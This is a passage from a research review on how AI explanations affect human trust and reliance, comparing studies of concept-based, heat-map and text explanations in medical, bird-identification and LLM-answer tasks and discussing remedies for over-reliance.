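Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with them. The evidence for the first two conditions comes from comparing the email and bird tasks, but the bird task was both less familiar and built on clearer concepts, so their effects cannot be separated. Correcting the concepts could also improve the bird model far more than the email model, which may account for part of the difference in results between the tasks.

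Concepts may not have helped more with birds than with emails. Compared with the label alone, editable concepts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.15 for emails and 1.39 for birds. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between these figures is not statistically significant (p is about 0.46, or about 0.33 without the people who never clicked). A study that combined familiar and unfamiliar tasks with clear and vague concepts could test each condition separately. For now, the evidence that clear concepts matter is somewhat stronger than the evidence that difficult tasks do, because people also used the boxes better when the concepts were clear. They corrected more of the AI's mistakes about birds and changed fewer of the concepts it had detected correctly.

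The evidence that interaction helps comes from people who chose to interact, so the benefit remains a plausible guess. A more reliable finding for designers is that in both studies, about a third of users never touched the boxes, and more than half of the Blackjack players with sliders ignored them. If a system helps only when users intervene, it will not help these people unless it prompts them, for example by asking them to confirm the one concept that would change the answer.

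Two further conditions concern the model. Correcting a concept can help only if the model then gives better answers. Developers can check this before recruiting participants by giving the model the true concepts and measuring its accuracy. The model must also make enough mistakes for a person to fix. The Blackjack players who saw the better model's concepts chose the right move 91 per cent of the time, but they would have done better by following every suggestion.

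## How the content of an explanation changes trust and reliance

An AI system can give right advice for a wrong reason, or support wrong advice with a reason that sounds convincing. A user can therefore meet four cases. The names in the table come from Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | Convincing: the user should accept the advice | Confusing: the user should accept the advice despite the explanation |
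| **Wrong advice** | Misleading: the user should reject the advice despite the explanation | Revealing: the user should notice the fault and reject the advice |

Researchers do not agree on what makes an explanation right. Suppose a system mistakes a Le Conte's sparrow for a Savannah sparrow "because it has a striped chest", but the bird in the photograph has a plain chest. The explanation is true of Savannah sparrows but not of this bird, though it may still be faithful to what the model detected. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, would count it as right because it fits the predicted species, while Kayser's group would count it as wrong because it does not fit the picture. The two studies' results for wrong advice are therefore hard to compare.

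Kayser and colleagues covered all four cases with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays with an AI system that suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, for each one and was right 70 per cent of the time. The system gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heat map for 20, a sentence or two in the style of a radiology report for 20, and both for the other 20. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, and the researchers split the explanations at the median rating, so a "wrong" explanation in this study means one from the lower-rated half.

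### Right advice with a right explanation

Here an explanation can only help people who would otherwise have rejected the advice. Familiar terms might make the explanation more persuasive. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study about bird identification, people liked concept-based explanations partly because birders teach each other the same way.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in clinicians' own terms. The system looks for criteria that dermatologists use, such as "grey patterns", and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. The explanation names the criteria and outlines them on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation.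 Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles. The average ratings are calculated from published subgroup figures.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
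| Average confidence in own diagnosis | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the system's diagnosis | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis made clinicians more accurate, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further (p = 0.34). The explanation did raise their confidence and trust (both p < 0.0001). Chanda and colleagues reported increases of 12 and 18 per cent, but the average ratings rose by only about 3.5 per cent. The larger figures seem to come from averaging the percentage change on each image, so that a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100 per cent.

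A second study did find better accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images, first with the system's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013), or by a little less than half an image per person. The researchers suggest several reasons why the result differed from that of 2024. The new system was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident about, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust as they worked. (The study therefore has nothing to add about either.)

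In both studies, clinicians saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's diagnosis twice without an explanation, so some of the changes may come from seeing the images again. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues responded to this objection by saying that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That makes memory an unlikely cause, but it does not rule out practice or a change in effort between the rounds.

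### Right advice with a wrong explanation

Here a user who spots the bad explanation may throw out good advice with it, and one who does not may learn something false.

Morrison and colleagues studied this with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. In one example, the system correctly names a Cerulean warbler but describes it as having a grey head, which the species lacks. The researchers first used a six-bird quiz to separate experts from non-experts. Participants then identified 12 birds, three for each of the four cases. For each bird, they gave their own answer, saw the system's answer, had to click to reveal its explanation, and answered again. Some people read sentences about the bird's features, and others saw three photographs of supposedly similar birds. The wording also ranged from "definitely" to "might be".

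Wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts, according to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). It also describes a follow-up in which people classified architectural styles. Wrong explanations made them worse at the task both with the AI's help and when they later worked alone, which is a warning for teaching systems. *Imperfections of XAI*, a later study of 136 participants by Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, most of them the same researchers, adds that people's cognitive style affects how they decide with different kinds of explanation.

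The sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues asked the same question about wrongly detected concepts, but it had too little data for an answer.

A system can also reach the right answer by a bad method, which the explanation accurately reports. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people object to this. The study showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's decision about whether the situation was dangerous. After judging the decision, participants saw five more photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The AI had used any feature that all five shared with the original, such as the person's distance from the tracks, and had ignored any feature that varied. Participants then rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

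| Feature | Rating when the AI used it | Rating when the AI ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| The person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background is irrelevant to danger, and an AI that relies on it may fail at another location, so careful users should have rated the AI lower for using it. On average, participants did not distinguish significantly between the AI that used the background and the one that ignored it (p = 0.100). Forty of the 59 had no clear preference, 14 preferred the AI that used the background and 5 preferred the one that ignored it. When the AI ignored distance, participants on average rated it higher if it used the background (p = 0.010).

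Participants had been warned in an instruction video that concept images can be too similar, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain the result. Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced the hard question of what the AI had learned with the easier question of whether the pictures showed things that matter. The evidence that people did not mind the background is stronger than the evidence that they sometimes preferred it, which comes from a few of the many combinations of features.

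In an earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), Müller also found that people preferred close matches. They gave equally low ratings to an AI whose concept images showed various actions on the tracks and to one whose images all showed the same wrong action, although the first AI may simply have learned the useful general concept of being on the tracks.

### Wrong advice with a right explanation

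An explanation can be accurate about an X-ray and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a list of open problems in the field, treats this case as perhaps worse than the previous one, because the explanation can persuade a user that wrong advice is right. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because nothing in the explanation conflicts with the doctor's existing beliefs.

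In the X-ray study, people who read a good text explanation of wrong advice were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.05). Across all cases where the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heat maps alone and 7.3 points lower than with both (both p < 0.05). So adding a heat map reduced the over-reliance seen with text alone.

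Overall scores were about the same in all four conditions despite these losses. People with text agreed with the system 67.3 per cent of the time, against an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. The extra agreement helped when the advice was right, which made up for the harm when it was wrong.

The clinicians in Chanda's first study also agreed with wrong diagnoses more often after seeing the explanation, by 4.8 percentage points on average. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the study neither establishes over-reliance nor rules it out.

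### Wrong advice with a wrong explanation

An explanation could do most to prevent mistakes when it has a visible fault, because the fault gives people reason to doubt the advice.

Kayser and colleagues analysed this case together with the convincing one because in both, the quality of the explanation matches that of the advice. In these cases, text with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, 7.1 over text alone and 4.5 over a heat map alone. (Another passage in the paper gives the gain as 4.3 points.) In the two mismatched cases, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heat maps than with no explanation, and 3.9 points lower with the combination (p = 0.06). Text alone showed neither pattern. People who read it tended to accept the advice whether the text was good or poor, which made them more accurate than the other groups when right advice came with a poor explanation.

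The practitioners still liked text best. They ranked heat maps last, below getting no explanation. On average, they thought the system with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the advice in both.

### Why explanations have these effects

One account is that people treat any fluent reason as evidence. If so, an explanation should increase their acceptance of right and wrong advice by about the same amount. The other account is that people check reasons, but only when checking takes little effort. In that case, explanations should help people tell good advice from bad only in tasks where the reasons are easy to check.

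Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for the first account in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 students visual puzzles made of abstract patterns with one panel missing. The students answered first alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or text written by a language model.

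| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made the students more confident (p = 0.010) but no more accurate (p = 0.960). The Connect 4 players similarly felt they had improved, regardless of what they had read. When the AI was wrong, the students answered 33 of 98 cases correctly both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, they answered 70 of 108 correctly before the explanation and 67 after. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect on accuracy. Answering a third time might also have raised confidence by itself, though answering a second time had not.

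*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a task in which people could hardly check the answers. High-school graduates judged whether a language model had correctly answered problems from a very difficult entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers in one of five conditions, with 25 people per condition. A *reasoning trace* is the text that some models generate before they answer. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

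| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

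Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their table does not fit this conclusion well. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two was 21 points with both the trace and the two-sided arguments. They also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest with the answer alone.

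Most of the differences are small for groups of this size. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54 to 47 per cent with two-sided arguments could easily be chance. The rise in acceptance of right answers with the trace is somewhat less likely to be chance (p is about 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons or for repeated judgements by the same person).

People's opinions of the explanations support the first account better. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83 per cent of the time, more often than any other kind, although a different model had written it after the answer was finished. They accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36 per cent when they did not, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent).

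Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports the second account. In it, 80 students answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. When they saw text explanations by a language model, students agreed with 89.2 per cent of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5 and 27.5 per cent when they saw the answer alone. Explanations raised overall accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent (p < 0.001), above the AI's own 60 per cent. In a similar experiment with the visual puzzles, students with text explanations corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors.

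Readers can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but they have to translate a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes. That would explain the contrast between the two experiments, although they also used different models. For the logic experiment, the paper reports the same test statistic for corrected errors as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is almost certainly a copying mistake. Separate tests support the gain in accuracy, but the gain in corrected errors may not be significant.

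The X-ray results are also consistent with this. A heat map shows where to look, which makes a sentence about the lungs easier to check, and the two together did best when the explanation's quality matched that of the advice. Wrong explanations of birds hurt non-experts more than experts, who had more knowledge to check them with. In Chanda's eye-tracking study, dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed (about 23 versus 17 when explanations were shown), so doubt was at least associated with closer inspection.

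Even when an explanation is easy to check, users have to know what would count as a fault. Anyone could see that the railway backgrounds were identical, but few people objected. On balance, the second account explains more of the results, because persuasion alone cannot produce the gains on the logic questions. The first account describes what happens when users cannot check or do not know what to look for. A direct test would keep the wording of an explanation fixed and vary only how easily people can compare it with the evidence.

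### Which of these studies used concepts

| Study | What users saw | Concept-based? |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | Dermatologists' criteria, outlined on the image | Yes |
| Müller and Klausing | Five photographs that share features | Yes, but without names |
| Morrison and colleagues | Sentences about a bird's features, or similar photographs | The sentences, in effect |
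| Kayser and colleagues | Report-style text, heat maps | No, though the text uses clinical terms |
| Cohen and colleagues | Free text, heat maps, probabilities | No |
| Palod and colleagues | Free text by language models | No |

The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from free-text explanations. It may not fully apply to a row of boxes marked "striped chest" and "white throat", which is less fluent and easier to compare with the picture. The Connect 4 sentences are in between, since they read like free text but are easy to check.

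The railway result probably overstates how hard it is to notice a problem when an explanation names the concept. Participants had to infer a feature from what five pictures had in common, whereas a label such as "gravel yard in the background" would have made the problem explicit. Müller and Klausing cite studies in which people noticed flaws in an AI's decisions when the explanation isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Their own study measured ratings, so it does not show whether anyone would have followed the AI's advice.

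### Remedies

A remedy for over-reliance should reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than it reduces acceptance of right advice, but many do not. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which several interventions reduced over-reliance on language models without improving appropriate reliance.

Palod's group favours showing evidence against the advice as a remedy, but its value depends on how often the AI is wrong. In their study it was wrong half the time, which gives sceptical people an advantage. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as in the study, but with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would judge correctly 66 per cent of the time with two-sided arguments and 72 per cent with the full trace. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably trust a better system more. The few participants who said they knew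 the answer immediately were right less often with two-sided arguments (62 per cent) than with the answer alone (80 per cent).

Contrastive explanations tell users why the AI's answer is better than the one they would probably have given. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that they improved people's own skills more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing accuracy, though users still relied on the AI considerably more than they should have.

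A concept bottleneck model could show counter-evidence without a second model to write it, because some of its concepts already count against its answer. None of these experiments tried this, but the email program, for example, could list "mentions an existing order" beside its warning as a reason to doubt the warning.

Showing the AI's probability for each possible answer had mixed results. On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's errors, more than any other group, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.055). On the logic questions, showing probabilities did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the language model often gave its wrong answers probabilities close to 100 per cent. The clinicians in Chanda's first study, who saw how certain the system was, gave it almost the same trust rating when its confidence was high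 (6.95) as when it was low (6.96).

Letting users alter concepts makes checking part of the task. The evidence from Bogani and colleagues that this helps is only suggestive, because the people who benefited had chosen to click and may have trusted the system less before they did.

Asking users for their own answer first addresses a different problem, which is that seeing an explanation before forming a view can anchor people to the AI's answer, as *In Search of Verifiability* points out. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that "cognitive forcing", which includes this kind of step, can reduce over-reliance. The visual-puzzle study suggests how this might work. When the AI contradicted them, the students who had been least sure of their first answer switched to the AI's 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those who had been most sure. This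 protects people whose confidence is justified, but people who are sure and wrong are also more likely to reject the correction. The step should therefore help most in work where people have a fair idea of what they know.
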